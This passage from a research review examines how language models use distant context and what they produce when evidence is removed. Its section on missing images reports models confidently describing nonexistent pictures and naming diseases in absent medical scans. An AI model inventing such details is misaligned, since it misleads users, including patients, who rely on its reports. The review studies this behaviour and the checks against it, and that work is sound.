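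At long range, the models given only nouns predicted slightly better than the models given every word. Deleting words can't, by definition, add usable information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect overfitting, meaning that the model with the full text learned quirks of its training articles that didn't carry over to new ones. Its perplexity was about 11 per cent higher on new text than on the training text. Filling the space left by the deleted words with nouns and verbs from further back barely changed the results. Llama 3.1 trained on roughly 100,000 times as much text, so current models may well not show this effect.

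All these percentages are shares of a small gain. Lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4 per cent, or about 0.06 bits per token. O'Connor and Andreas also caution that their results concern next-word prediction, and that the same analysis might give very different results for answering questions or summarising a document.

### The few tokens that need distant text

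An average improvement of 0.06 bits per token could mean that every token becomes slightly easier to predict. It could also mean that one token in a hundred becomes 6 bits more predictable, or 64 times as probable, while the other 99 don't change. Those rare tokens, such as the murderer's name in a detective novel, may be the ones that show whether a model has followed the text.

*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) found that shuffling or replacing text more than 2,000 tokens back had very little effect on a long-context transformer's overall perplexity, and shuffling even improved it slightly. Distant text did affect the model's predictions for particular groups of tokens. Deleting the distant occurrences of words that were about to appear again made those words harder to predict. Word order in the distant text also affected predictions of tokens inside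 words that the tokenizer had split into several pieces.

In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much context Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B need to predict individual tokens. They chose tokens that a model predicted correctly from the full text, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than that of the runner-up. Then they hid all but the last 32 tokens of context and gradually restored the rest until the model made the same confident prediction again. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, the models needed no more than the last 96 tokens to predict 75 to 80 per cent of the chosen tokens. This was true even of government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters.

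The test Vakilian and colleagues used somewhat overstates how well short contexts work. It leaves out every token the model got wrong, and it stops adding context once the right token has a clear lead, even if more text would have made that token much more probable. They also tried requiring the probabilities of all possible next tokens to be close to those the model gives with the full text. Models then needed more context, and under a strict version many predictions needed nearly the whole text, mostly in the shorter documents.

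Researchers suspected that models learn to favour common words that fit the last few sentences because so many tokens in training are easy to predict from nearby text. To counteract this, they compared the model's predictions from the full text with those from only the last 32 tokens. Where the two differed a lot, they raised the probabilities of the tokens that the longer text had made more likely. This improved answers to questions about long documents, which suggests that a model can contain evidence from distant text and still give it too little weight when choosing a word.

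*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that several groups had found a model's ordinary perplexity on long texts to be a poor indicator of how well it understands them. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed LongPPL, which computes perplexity only over the tokens that depend on distant text. LongPPL tracks performance on tasks that require a long context.

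LongPPL uses a reference model to pick out the tokens. In the version used in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B processes each document twice, once in full and once with only about 4,000 tokens of context. A token qualifies if the model assigns it a probability above about 13.5 per cent with the full context, and if that probability is at least 7.4 times what the model assigns with the short context. In 10,000 US government reports, each cut to about 32,000 tokens, 1.42 per cent of the tokens qualified. The number per report ranged from 6 to 7,127.

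A factor of 7.4 is a reduction of 2.9 bits, so the improvement on these rare tokens alone lowers the reference model's average surprisal by at least 0.04 bits per token. That is not much less than O'Connor and Andreas found for a much shorter context. A larger group, 25 per cent of tokens, were easy to predict with the full context but slightly easier with only the nearby text.

The gains may not be confined to a few tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) notes that perplexity still falls when the context grows from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, although human writers seldom refer that far back except in cases such as foreshadowing. It asks whether the improvement comes only from such cases, or whether distant text also helps a model predict words that a person would write from nearby text alone. LongPPL can't answer this question because its thresholds exclude smaller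 gains. It doesn't count a token that becomes three times as probable with the full context, so the 1.42 per cent doesn't include every token that benefits.

How well a model predicts the dependent tokens is partly a matter of training. Qiao and colleagues first trained models on short sequences and then on sequences of 32,000 tokens. Across 109 combinations of model size and amounts of training, they found that

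log LongPPL = A/Nᵅ + B/Sᵝ + C/Lᵞ + D

where N is the number of parameters, S the amount of short-sequence training, L the amount of long-sequence training, and the other letters are constants. A formula fitted to the smaller models predicted the results of one more than three times as big (R² = 0.95). When they added S and L together as if the two kinds of training were interchangeable, the predictions were worse (R² = 0.85). The best fit has a negative D, so the formula can't hold indefinitely, since it would eventually predict a surprisal below zero.

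The scores of one model with 1.2 billion parameters on long-context tests were still rising after about 100 billion tokens of long-sequence training. A measurement of how much context a model uses therefore describes that model at that point in its training, and may underestimate what the same design could do with more training.

### Code lengths out to 10,000 characters

Shannon thought that the entropy of English levelled off after about 100 letters of context. Scheibner and colleagues estimated it with up to about 10,000 letters. They used three models with public weights (OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B) and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves. For each amount of context, they computed the average code length of the next token in real text and converted it to bits per character.

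On a large collection of web pages, the code length kept falling slowly as the context grew, up to the longest context measured, about 10,000 characters or some 2,000 tokens. Beyond 1,000 characters, results from the three public models agreed almost perfectly, although the models differ in their training data, tokenizers and, in one case, size. The curve therefore probably reflects the text more than any one network. The results differed more for short contexts, where spelling and grammar should matter most.

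As the context grows, a rising share of tokens become almost fully predictable to the model. The growth of this group and a general fall in uncertainty about the other tokens contribute about equally to the drop in the model's average uncertainty. The near-certainty is mostly justified, because the code lengths of the tokens that actually follow also cluster near zero. The group does not appear when the context is short, so it does not seem to come from local rules of spelling and grammar. This fits the LongPPL results, in which distant text makes a big difference to some tokens and little to most.

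Code lengths for poetry are much longer than those for web pages or Wikipedia and, unlike them, seem to reach a real plateau. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether poems contain less long-range structure or the models have just seen too few of them.

They could track the fourth model during training. Its code lengths at short contexts came close to their final values early, while those at long contexts kept improving slowly. A model apparently learns to use nearby text first and distant text much later, which agrees with the continuing gains that Qiao and colleagues measured.

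The long-range structure is also visible without a language model. Scheibner and colleagues counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance and computed the mutual information between them. Most of the mutual information disappears within 5 to 10 characters, but on the web pages a small remainder extends over thousands. Over that range, doubling the distance reduces it by only about 8 per cent. On Wikipedia the remainder is smaller and seems to fall faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

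### Why the code length keeps falling

Distant parts of a text can be correlated without depending on each other directly. If each person in a row copies the hat of the person before them, the first and last hats match, but anyone who can see the second-last hat learns nothing more about the last one by seeing the first. If direct dependence in English had a maximum range, the code length would stop falling once the context exceeded it. Scheibner and colleagues take the continued fall as evidence of direct dependence across nearly 10,000 characters. An ordinary example would be a person's name that is introduced on page one and next used on page four.

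A hidden property of the whole document, such as its topic, style or vocabulary, could produce a similar curve. The same thing happens when predicting tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Each toss is independent of the others, but every earlier toss helps because it improves the estimate of the bias. After 100 tosses, the prediction loss is still about 0.007 bits per toss higher than it would be if the bias were known, and after 1,000 it is about 0.0007 bits higher.

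The simplest version of this idea treats a document as words drawn at random from a bag that suits its topic. Scheibner and colleagues object that, because the code length has not levelled off, the entropy of the words within one bag would have to be less than half a bit per character, or only a few bits per word. The shuffling experiments are also evidence against it. If the words came from a bag, their order would not matter and another passage on the same topic would be nearly as good, but O'Connor and Andreas found large losses both when they shuffled the words and when they substituted another passage.

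De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, develops a richer version, in which each document has its own grammar. The random language model is a mathematical model, unrelated to neural networks, that generates sentences by applying randomly weighted grammatical rules. De Giuli assumes that each rule has a switch whose setting varies from document to document, and that a reader learns the setting the first time the document uses the rule. If a text of K tokens has used p(K) different rules, the reader has learned p(K) bits about its grammar. The predicted code length, in bits per character, is then

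L(K) = L∞ + [p(K + 1) − p(K)] / c

where c is the number of characters per token and L∞ is what remains once the reader knows the grammar completely.

New rules, like new words, become rarer as a document goes on. Suppose, for illustration, that p(K) is 10 times the square root of K. A text of 100 tokens has then used 100 rules and is adding a new one every two tokens. By 10,000 tokens, it has used 1,000 rules and is adding a new one only every 20 tokens. At five characters per token, the loss from not knowing the grammar falls from 0.1 to 0.01 bits per character. The loss falls more slowly than it does for the coin because the document keeps introducing unknowns. With the coin's single unknown, every tenfold increase in data cuts the loss tenfold.

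De Giuli read values off the curves published by Scheibner and colleagues and fitted the formula to them. The fits are good over most of the range. The fitted limit L∞ is 0.69 to 0.84 bits per character for web pages and Wikipedia and 1.20 for poetry. But the formula has three adjustable numbers for each curve, and De Giuli adjusted some of the fits by hand, so it is not hard to match a smooth curve with a slowly flattening tail.

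The fitted grammars, however, have only about 50 to 140 hidden symbols, whereas De Giuli's analysis of word frequencies suggests about 10,000 for English. Assuming that each new rule reveals a twentieth of a bit instead of a whole bit would reconcile the two estimates, but the data don't determine that value. The measured code lengths for Llama and Qwen also keep falling over the last fivefold increase in context, where the formula has almost levelled off. De Giuli's account and the one that Scheibner and colleagues prefer make different predictions in this range, so measurements on longer contexts could help decide between them.

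The two accounts overlap more than their descriptions suggest, because distant parts of the text depend on each other for anyone who can't see the hidden grammar. De Giuli's account differs in claiming that the sentences would be independent of one another for a reader who knew the grammar. That seems implausible for a story unless the hidden properties also include who the characters are and what has happened to them, in which case the "grammar" would be close to a description of the subject.

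*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) models how a text divides into smaller and smaller parts. A story has a few main episodes, each episode has a few events, and so on down to single words. The model places dividers at random among a text's tokens to cut it into at most K chunks, then cuts each chunk in the same way. For ten tokens and K = 4, there are 286 ways to place the three dividers, so the first cut carries log₂ 286, or about 8.2 bits. Adding up all the cuts in a long text gives about 3.6 bits per token.

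That is very close to the code length of 3.7 bits per token that Llama 3.3 70B achieved on 925 Reddit stories. To check whether real texts divide like this, Zhong and colleagues had other language models divide them into coherent chunks. The chunk sizes best fitted K = 2 for AI-written children's stories, 3 for children's stories by people, 4 for the Reddit stories and 6 for modern poems. Code lengths rise in the same order, and the predicted values are close to the measured ones for all four.

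The agreement is hard to interpret because the calculation counts only the ways of dividing a text, not the choice of words within the chunks. Word choice must also carry information, so the tree should account for only part of the total. The chunk sizes are also weak evidence about meaning, since cutting the same stories at random matches the predicted sizes at least as well. However, the language models' chunks lined up with grammatical clauses much more often than random chunks did.

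The tree doesn't explain why the code length keeps falling, because in long texts its entropy is proportional to length, which gives a constant number of bits per token. At most, the tree explains why that number is about 3.6 for fiction and higher for poetry. Direct dependence and gradual identification of a document's properties are still better candidate explanations for the slow decline, and a real text probably involves both.

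### Summarising the context in a few numbers

If a model uses information from thousands of earlier tokens, it might keep many separate details or reduce them to a compact summary. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied this from the model's outputs alone. They took up to 10,000 passages as histories and another 10,000 as futures, and joined each history to each future. For every combination, they recorded the model's log-probabilities for the next token. The results form a table with a row for each history.

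If the histories had nothing in common, every row would have to be stored separately. The researchers found that each row was close to a weighted sum of a much smaller set of patterns, which means that the table has approximately low rank. The model then treats a history h as a short list of numbers φ(h) and a future f as another list ψ(f), with

log P(f | h) ≈ φ(h) · ψ(f)

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

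The strength of the patterns falls off roughly as a power of their rank. In OLMo 7B, the i-th strongest pattern has a strength proportional to i to the power −0.54. The error from dropping the weaker patterns depends on the sum of their squared strengths. If the exponent is steeper than −1/2, that sum stays finite however large the table becomes, so a fixed number of patterns can reach a given accuracy, whereas a shallower exponent requires more patterns as the table grows. An untrained OLMo 1B had an exponent of about −0.37, and the low-rank structure appeared early in training.

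Golowich and colleagues then used this structure to generate text. They expressed a target passage as a weighted combination of nonsense passages made by shuffling tokens, and found the weights by comparing the model's predictions after each passage. To continue the target, they gave the model only the nonsense passages and combined its predictions using those weights. The continuations were coherent and clearly contained information from the target. Over 15 tokens, their total divergence from the model's normal predictions was 4.95, compared with 17.56 for the same model when it saw only the last five tokens of the target. Some information about the target enters through the weights, because finding them requires running the model on the target.

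They also proved that a table has an exact rank of at most d at every point in a text if and only if a simple machine that stores d numbers can reproduce the model. For each new token, the machine multiplies its stored numbers by that token's matrix. The rule for updating belief states in a hidden Markov model is nearly the same, so we would expect low rank in a network that tracks the hidden state of its subject. A running estimate of a document's topic and style could also have low rank. Because the approximation is judged by its average error, it could be wrong about the rare tokens that depend on one distant detail.

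### What the measurements decide

Between 75 and 80 per cent of tokens need no more than 96 tokens of context, so the statistical view is right that most tokens gain little from text beyond what is nearby, though even 96 tokens is well beyond the reach of ordinary n-gram counts. But shuffling text at least 256 tokens away destroyed most of its value to a small transformer, which contradicts the view's prediction that the order of distant words would hardly matter. The view also doesn't readily explain why some tokens become nearly certain only after thousands of characters.

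The world-model view predicts those tokens, but they don't establish it. A government report may repeat an agency's full name 20 pages after introducing it, and a model can complete the name by copying. The report may also end with a recommendation that follows from figures on earlier pages, and predicting that could require the model to represent what the report is about. LongPPL counts both kinds of token the same way, and the 2021 study of distant text found that much of the text's effect was on words the model could copy.

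The view that models rely on many partial patterns predicted that distant text would help with some kinds of information and not others. The uneven gains seem to favour this view, but an ideal reader's gains would be uneven too. A reader doesn't need the first chapter of a book to predict "the" after "in", but may need it to predict the name of the narrator's sister. O'Connor and Andreas raise the same problem when they ask whether their results reflect a limit of transformers or a property of English, and they suggest comparing models with people.

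To tell inference from copying, researchers can remove the words a model could copy from its context while leaving enough evidence to work out the answer. If the model still predicts the right word, it must have done more than copy.

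## What models produce when most of the evidence is removed

Even with nothing to copy, a model can give the right answer without working it out. Suppose someone asks a model what colour the banana in a photograph is but forgets to attach the photograph. "Yellow" is a good guess, because most bananas in photographs are yellow. If the person mentions that the banana isn't ripe yet, "green" becomes the better answer. Both answers sound equally sensible, but a model that says "green" has probably used the remark.

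Bayes' rule shows how the clues and the usual answer combine:

P(answer | clues) ∝ P(clues | answer) × P(answer)

The last term is how common the answer is, and the one before it is how well the answer explains the clues. Suppose 90 per cent of photographed bananas are yellow and the rest green, and people mention unripeness for 60 per cent of the green ones and 2 per cent of the yellow ones. Multiplying the two terms gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for green and 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for yellow, so when someone mentions unripeness, the chance that the banana is green is 0.06/0.078, or 77 per cent. But a model that ignored every remark and always answered "yellow" would be right 90 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore need cases where the clues favour an answer other than the usual one to find out whether a model uses them.

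### Passages in nonsense words

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced most of the content words in a text (nouns, verbs, adjectives and so on) with pronounceable nonsense and asked models to translate the result into English. They kept the word order, function words such as "if" and "over", endings such as -ing and -ed, and numerals. No rule connects a word to its replacement, but each word gets the same replacement throughout a passage.

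Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered most of one of the passages, which explains that federal law overrides state law in the United States. The table lists clues a reader could use to do the same, but nobody has traced the steps Gemini took.

| What remains in the text | What it suggests | Original | Gemini's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Phlaint" occurs nine times, mostly after "sprarb" or "strith" | One subject that comes in two kinds | Federal law, state law | Federal law, state law |
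| Sprarb phlaint "has phlol over" any strith's phlaint | One kind outranks the other, and there are many striths | Has priority over | Has supremacy over |
| If the two kinds "lyss", one "is whoaped" | A rule for settling conflicts | Conflicts, invalidated | Conflicts, invalidated |
| "In the Staught Splunk", with capitals | A two-word place name that takes "the" and contains striths | United States | United States |
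| Something "should be phalped on the thwirrs of" certain objects | Information that people put on objects | Labels of medical devices | Labels of cigarettes |
| "Splisk", with a capital, "gninched a phlaint" | A strith that passed a law | Massachusetts | "[a State]" |

No single clue in the first four rows identifies the subject, but few subjects fit all the clues. The last two rows have too few clues to identify what was removed. Nothing in the text suggests medical devices, and cigarette warnings are probably the most familiar example of a legally required label. Gemini left a placeholder for the state.

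Other passages came from texts too new for the models to have seen in training. One came from an ESPN article about an American football player, which the researchers tested on the day it appeared. The player's "88 receptions for 884 yards" became "88 plonges for 884 spelchs", which Gemini translated correctly. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas suggest that Gemini recognized the topic as football from the numbers, which then helped it translate other phrases, such as one about a one-year, $12 million deal. But Gemini named the wrong teams. It also turned years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth", which lost the writer's point that the team was buying the player at his peak.

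In a recent Reddit post, someone in the Netherlands asked whether a kind of breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated the nonsense version of the post as a question about the flavour enhancer MSG in the United States. It kept the story, in which a couple buy some food, taste it at home, read the label and then find conflicting advice. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 changed the MSG to smoked beef from a Dutch supermarket, and changed a search on "Google and Wikipedia" to one in English and Dutch, as in the original. Restoring one word helped o3 work out several others because the missing words depend on one another.

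Much of the meaning survived the removal of familiar word sequences, contrary to what the statistical view predicts. However, a phrase like "has ___ over" is itself a familiar sequence with a gap, much like the wildcard rules that Nguyen compared with a transformer. The view that models rely on many partial patterns roughly predicted the output, which was the right kind of text with invented details. But those details don't count against an internal model of the subject, because anyone who had to produce a complete translation would have to invent details where the clues ran out.

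These are selected examples. The paper's only overall measurement covers 150 passages of 250 words each, from fiction, podcasts, films and television. Each original and its translation are converted to vectors, and the paper plots how similar they are. The scores are hard to interpret because there is no baseline, such as the similarity between two unrelated texts of the same kind. In January 2026 the researchers said a full account of the results was forthcoming, but none seems to have appeared since.

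### The same passage with blanks

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also replaced every content word in the legal passage with "BLANK", which hides both capital letters and repeated words. Gemini 3 Pro still produced a passage about federal law overriding state law. This time the state was Massachusetts, as in the original, but the state law required warnings on cigarette packages instead of information on hearing aids.

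Some of this can't have come from the remaining text. The original says that when the two kinds of law conflict, "the state law is invalidated and the federal law is followed". Swapping "state" and "federal" in that sentence would leave the blanked version unchanged, so the blanked version doesn't show which law is followed. Gemini must have relied on what it had learned about American law. "Hearing aid labels" and "cigarette package labels" both fit "BLANK BLANK BLANKs" equally well. Massachusetts fills a single blank, but 40 of the 50 states have one-word names, so picking the right one takes about 5 bits that the text doesn't contain.

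Gemini may have seen the passage in training, since it comes from the published supplement to a 2020 paper. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas can't rule this out, but they have never seen a model recover the hearing aids, which suggests that models don't recall the whole passage. Gemini could instead have worked out the topic from the grammar, then filled in the state and the product from a 2001 US Supreme Court case. In that case, the Court struck down Massachusetts restrictions on cigarette advertising because federal law on cigarette labelling overrode them.

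Models can also rely almost entirely on recognizing a famous text. They identified Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" from its first stanza with almost every word blanked. The pattern of small words and line breaks was enough for them to recognize the poem, which they could then recite from memory.

### Learning words by playing

*The Gostak* is a 2001 text adventure, a game played by typing commands and reading the results. It uses English grammar with an invented vocabulary, and opens in "the delcot of tondam, where gitches frike and duscats glake". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas let a model play it unaided. When the model typed "Inspect glauds", the game replied "That's not a dape I recognise", which suggests that a dape is a command. When the model typed "Vorl glauds", the game asked which of five glauds the model meant, so "vorl" had to be a verb the game accepts.

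After ten minutes of play, the model correctly defined "dape" as a valid command. Its training data may have included players' dictionaries of the game, but the researchers report that models without web access can't translate the words at all until they have played, so the evidence from playing matters. Still, about half of the 14 definitions in the paper amount to "some kind of action or interaction", a safe guess for a verb in any text adventure.

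### Invented languages

In most of these tests, knowing what people usually write helps. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, designed tasks in which that knowledge leads to the wrong answer. They described the rules of fictional languages in plain English, gave no example sentences and asked models to write in those languages. They were testing a strong version of the stochastic-parrot argument, which holds that surface statistics explain everything a language model does. They collected 50 outputs per model for each rule from GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, counting Qwen3 with reasoning on and with reasoning off as two models.

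In one task, the researchers asked for an ordinary English story, then an ordinary story with a list of rare letter pairs in the prompt, then a story in a new language built from those pairs. A model that merely repeated material from its prompt would use the pairs about equally often in the last two stories. The table shows the median percentage of letter pairs in the output that were on the list.

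| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, pairs listed in the prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 0 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 0 | 3.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0.03 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The low figure for Qwen3 with reasoning on is mostly due to extra English text around its stories. Without that text, its median is 62.9 per cent. Llama 3 showed no reliable difference between the last two conditions. The test counts only letter pairs, so a meaningless string of the right pairs would pass. It shows that most of the models respond to the content of the instruction, but not that they wrote anything resembling a language.

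In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb, ending in -qw, to every main verb. English writers tend to put related verbs near each other, so adding an irrelevant one goes against what the models had learned. When the prompt also asked for verbs with unrelated meanings, the paired verbs became less similar for every model, but the models marked fewer verbs correctly.

The most demanding tasks were translations with about 15 to 17 rules each. In one, -qw marks the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, while -jx changes from present to past. A model that copies the ending of a past-tense verb therefore puts the sentence in the future. Zimmerman and colleagues tested whether each output was closer to the answer key than a random string was. Every model passed, but the correct answers share letters with the prompt, so a model might pass just by copying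 fragments of the prompt.

In a harder version without this overlap, the correct answer consists mainly of digits and punctuation marks that don't appear in the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 with reasoning on had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 both 0. Qwen3 occasionally matched an answer key exactly. The researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts. The models are therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers.

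The researchers call their result an existence proof. One clear exception refutes the claim that language models can never get beyond surface patterns, and Qwen3's translations are hard to explain by surface patterns alone. But the tests check only parts of each rule, on tasks chosen for their difficulty, so they don't show how often models follow new rules in general. The paper also extends its conclusion to base models, where the evidence is much weaker. Llama 3, the base model in the study, did worst on the story task and showed no detectable success on the harder translation.

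### Questions without the question

Researchers can also remove the evidence that a question depends on and check whether a model's score falls to chance. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to answer multiple-choice tests from the options alone. The table gives its percentage accuracy on questions it had not trained on.

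| Test | Chance | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more options | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 10 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA v2, common misconceptions | 50 | 83 |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10 | 51 |

In O'Connor and Andreas's terms, the options contain usable information about the answer. Some of it comes from the way test writers produce wrong options. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and the trained model could evidently tell many of them from the right answer. These scores reflect the tests more than the way models normally answer them, since the same model scored only 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro's options without the special training.

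In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions, without training them for the task. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 per cent on ARC, a school science test where chance is 25 per cent. The researchers then read 180 explanations that three models wrote before answering. In some, the model relied on superficial cues, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in 83 per cent of cases where the model chose correctly and 9 per cent of cases where it chose wrongly.

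If a model sees the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium without the question, it could infer that the question may well be about renewable resources, because trees are the only one listed. That inference uses some of the knowledge the question was meant to test, so a high score without the question doesn't prove that a model relies on shallow cues. The evidence for how models reach their answers is weaker than the scores, because a written explanation need not match the computation behind the answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks for mismatches and found none, but they treat the explanations only as soft evidence. They also can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

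### Pictures that aren't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested a case close to that of the missing banana photograph. They asked models questions about images without supplying the images or mentioning that they were missing. The table compares accuracy, in per cent, without and with the images. The figures without images come from the researchers' counts of correct answers.

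| Test | Chance | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, microscope images | 20 | 44, then 62 | 45, then 64 | 32, then 69 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, medical cases | 20 | 44, then 66 | 49, then 66 | 38, then 78 |
| MMMU-Pro, academic subjects | 25 | 48, then 76 | 50, then 68 | 45, then 81 |

Asadi and colleagues report that models keep 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without images, averaged over six tests. In the table the share ranges from 47 to 75 per cent, and part of it comes from lucky guesses. Random guessing among five options would earn about a third of GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA with images. After chance is subtracted from the scores with and without images, GPT-5.1 keeps 57 per cent on that test and Gemini 3 Pro keeps 25 per cent. The text of the questions clearly helps, but the images help too, and how much they help depends on the model.

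On 200 questions written to refer to images that did not exist, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, 200 times for each of five kinds of image, it named diseases far more often than it reported a normal result. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes this as filling in the most likely image for the question. People tend to ask about an image because it shows something noteworthy, so the most likely image is not a typical one. The model falls back on what usually accompanies such a question in its training data, which may differ from what is usual in the world.

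GPT-5.1 did worse on all three tests when the prompt said the image was missing and told it to guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model answers in a different mode when it proceeds as if it had an image, using cues it otherwise ignores. They didn't look inside the model, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Examples with the wrong labels

Users often show a model a few solved examples before giving it a new case, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". The examples might teach the model how to assign the labels, or they might only cue a task it learned in training. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this by replacing the labels with random ones, using models of that time, up to GPT-3, and usually 16 examples. Performance typically fell by no more than 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it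 by 3 to 16 points in most setups, so the models did use the examples, but mainly to identify the kind of text, the possible labels and the format.

Random labels are a mild test because, with two labels, about half are still correct. Labeling every example wrongly lowered one model's classification score by nearly 10 points, but the model still did better than it did with no examples. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that process sound. Examples with shuffled labels still conveyed the format and the set of labels.

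Later experiments made the labels conflict with the usual answer more consistently. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, swapped "positive" and "negative" in every example. With eight correctly labelled film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B classified 92.5 per cent of new ones correctly. With eight swapped examples, it gave the true label 47.4 per cent of the time and the swapped one 52.6 per cent, so it followed neither meaning consistently. The paper reports its main measure as exactly zero, but no other result was possible, because an answer would have to match both the true label and its opposite to count. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all its models, including two with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, learned swapped labels on some tasks.

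Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reproduced the result for random labels on six newer models with up to 8 billion parameters, then gave all eight examples the same label. When that label was "cat", the models labelled descriptions of dogs correctly at most 12 per cent of the time. In Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers still encoded "dog", but later layers overrode it. Eight identical labels are good evidence that the expected answer is always "cat", so the model may be following the examples correctly. When Liu instead used a mixture of nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2 per cent and put 42 to 67 per cent on the nonsense labels. Liu takes this as evidence that models do not infer the task from the examples, but a person shown only nonsense labels would probably answer with one too.

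### Separating inference from the usual answer

Using new texts, as Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas did with the ESPN article, rules out recall of a particular passage but not the use of general knowledge, which is presumably where the wrong football teams came from. Altering the facts is a stricter control. For the blanked legal passage, researchers could invent a federation in which state law overrides federal law, leave just enough words to show this, and check whether the model still writes that federal law prevails.

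In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of control to labelling political texts. They gave models a list of categories such as "rally" and "march" but attached each definition to a different name. A model that follows the definitions should then use the new names. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Mistral 7B, a small model, did so.

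| Texts | Follows the new definition | Keeps the usual label | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests, 8 categories | 10.8 | 55.8 | 12.5 |
| Political violence in Pakistan, 12 categories | 12.9 | 20.9 | 8.3 |
| Party manifestos, 49 categories | 3.2 | 30.3 | 2.0 |

The model followed the new definitions only slightly more often than chance, and slightly less often than chance on the protest texts. Training two small models on correctly labelled texts increased how often they kept the usual label by 5 to 29 points, but did not reliably improve how well they followed the definitions. Examples that matched the new definitions made models follow those definitions much more often. Keeping the usual label is not always a mistake, since a person who read a definition of a march under the heading "rally" might suspect a misprint.

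Changing a detail can also reveal a shortcut in a single question. Balepur and colleagues describe a question about how best to demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as the options. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the engine, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

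Researchers also need to know what a model could score without the evidence. The simplest baseline always gives the most common answer. If 70 per cent of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a model can score 70 per cent by always answering "yes". A stronger baseline is a model trained on everything except the evidence. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat all the leading models that were given the images, and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

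Asadi and colleagues suggest removing every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three-quarters of each test. Luck accounts for part of that, because three models guessing independently among five options would remove 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, of the questions. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent with the images, which is below chance. The filter left mainly questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, so it may make models look worse at using images than they are.

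Finally, a model can say that the evidence is missing, but whether it does depends heavily on the prompt. With instructions typical of such tests, most of the models that Asadi and colleagues studied described missing images 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Balepur and colleagues told their models to use "any strategy necessary", and adding "I don't know" as an option changed most scores by only a few points. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah (2026) found that 14 models answered without relevant visual evidence 57 to 75 per cent of the time. A separate program that checks whether the image matches the question, and withholds the answer if it doesn't, reduced the rate to 7.5 per cent.

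Such a check doesn't show whether a model used a relevant image it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the answer alone can't show this, and compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image. If the two agree, the model may have ignored the image, or the image may have shown what the question led the model to expect.

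## How little input, training or model capacity coherent text needs

Besides taking evidence out of prompts, researchers have shrunk the model, the input and the training signal to find out when text stops being coherent. A surprisingly small model, input or training signal can be enough to produce coherent text, but in every case something else in the experiment is large.

### Children's stories from very small models

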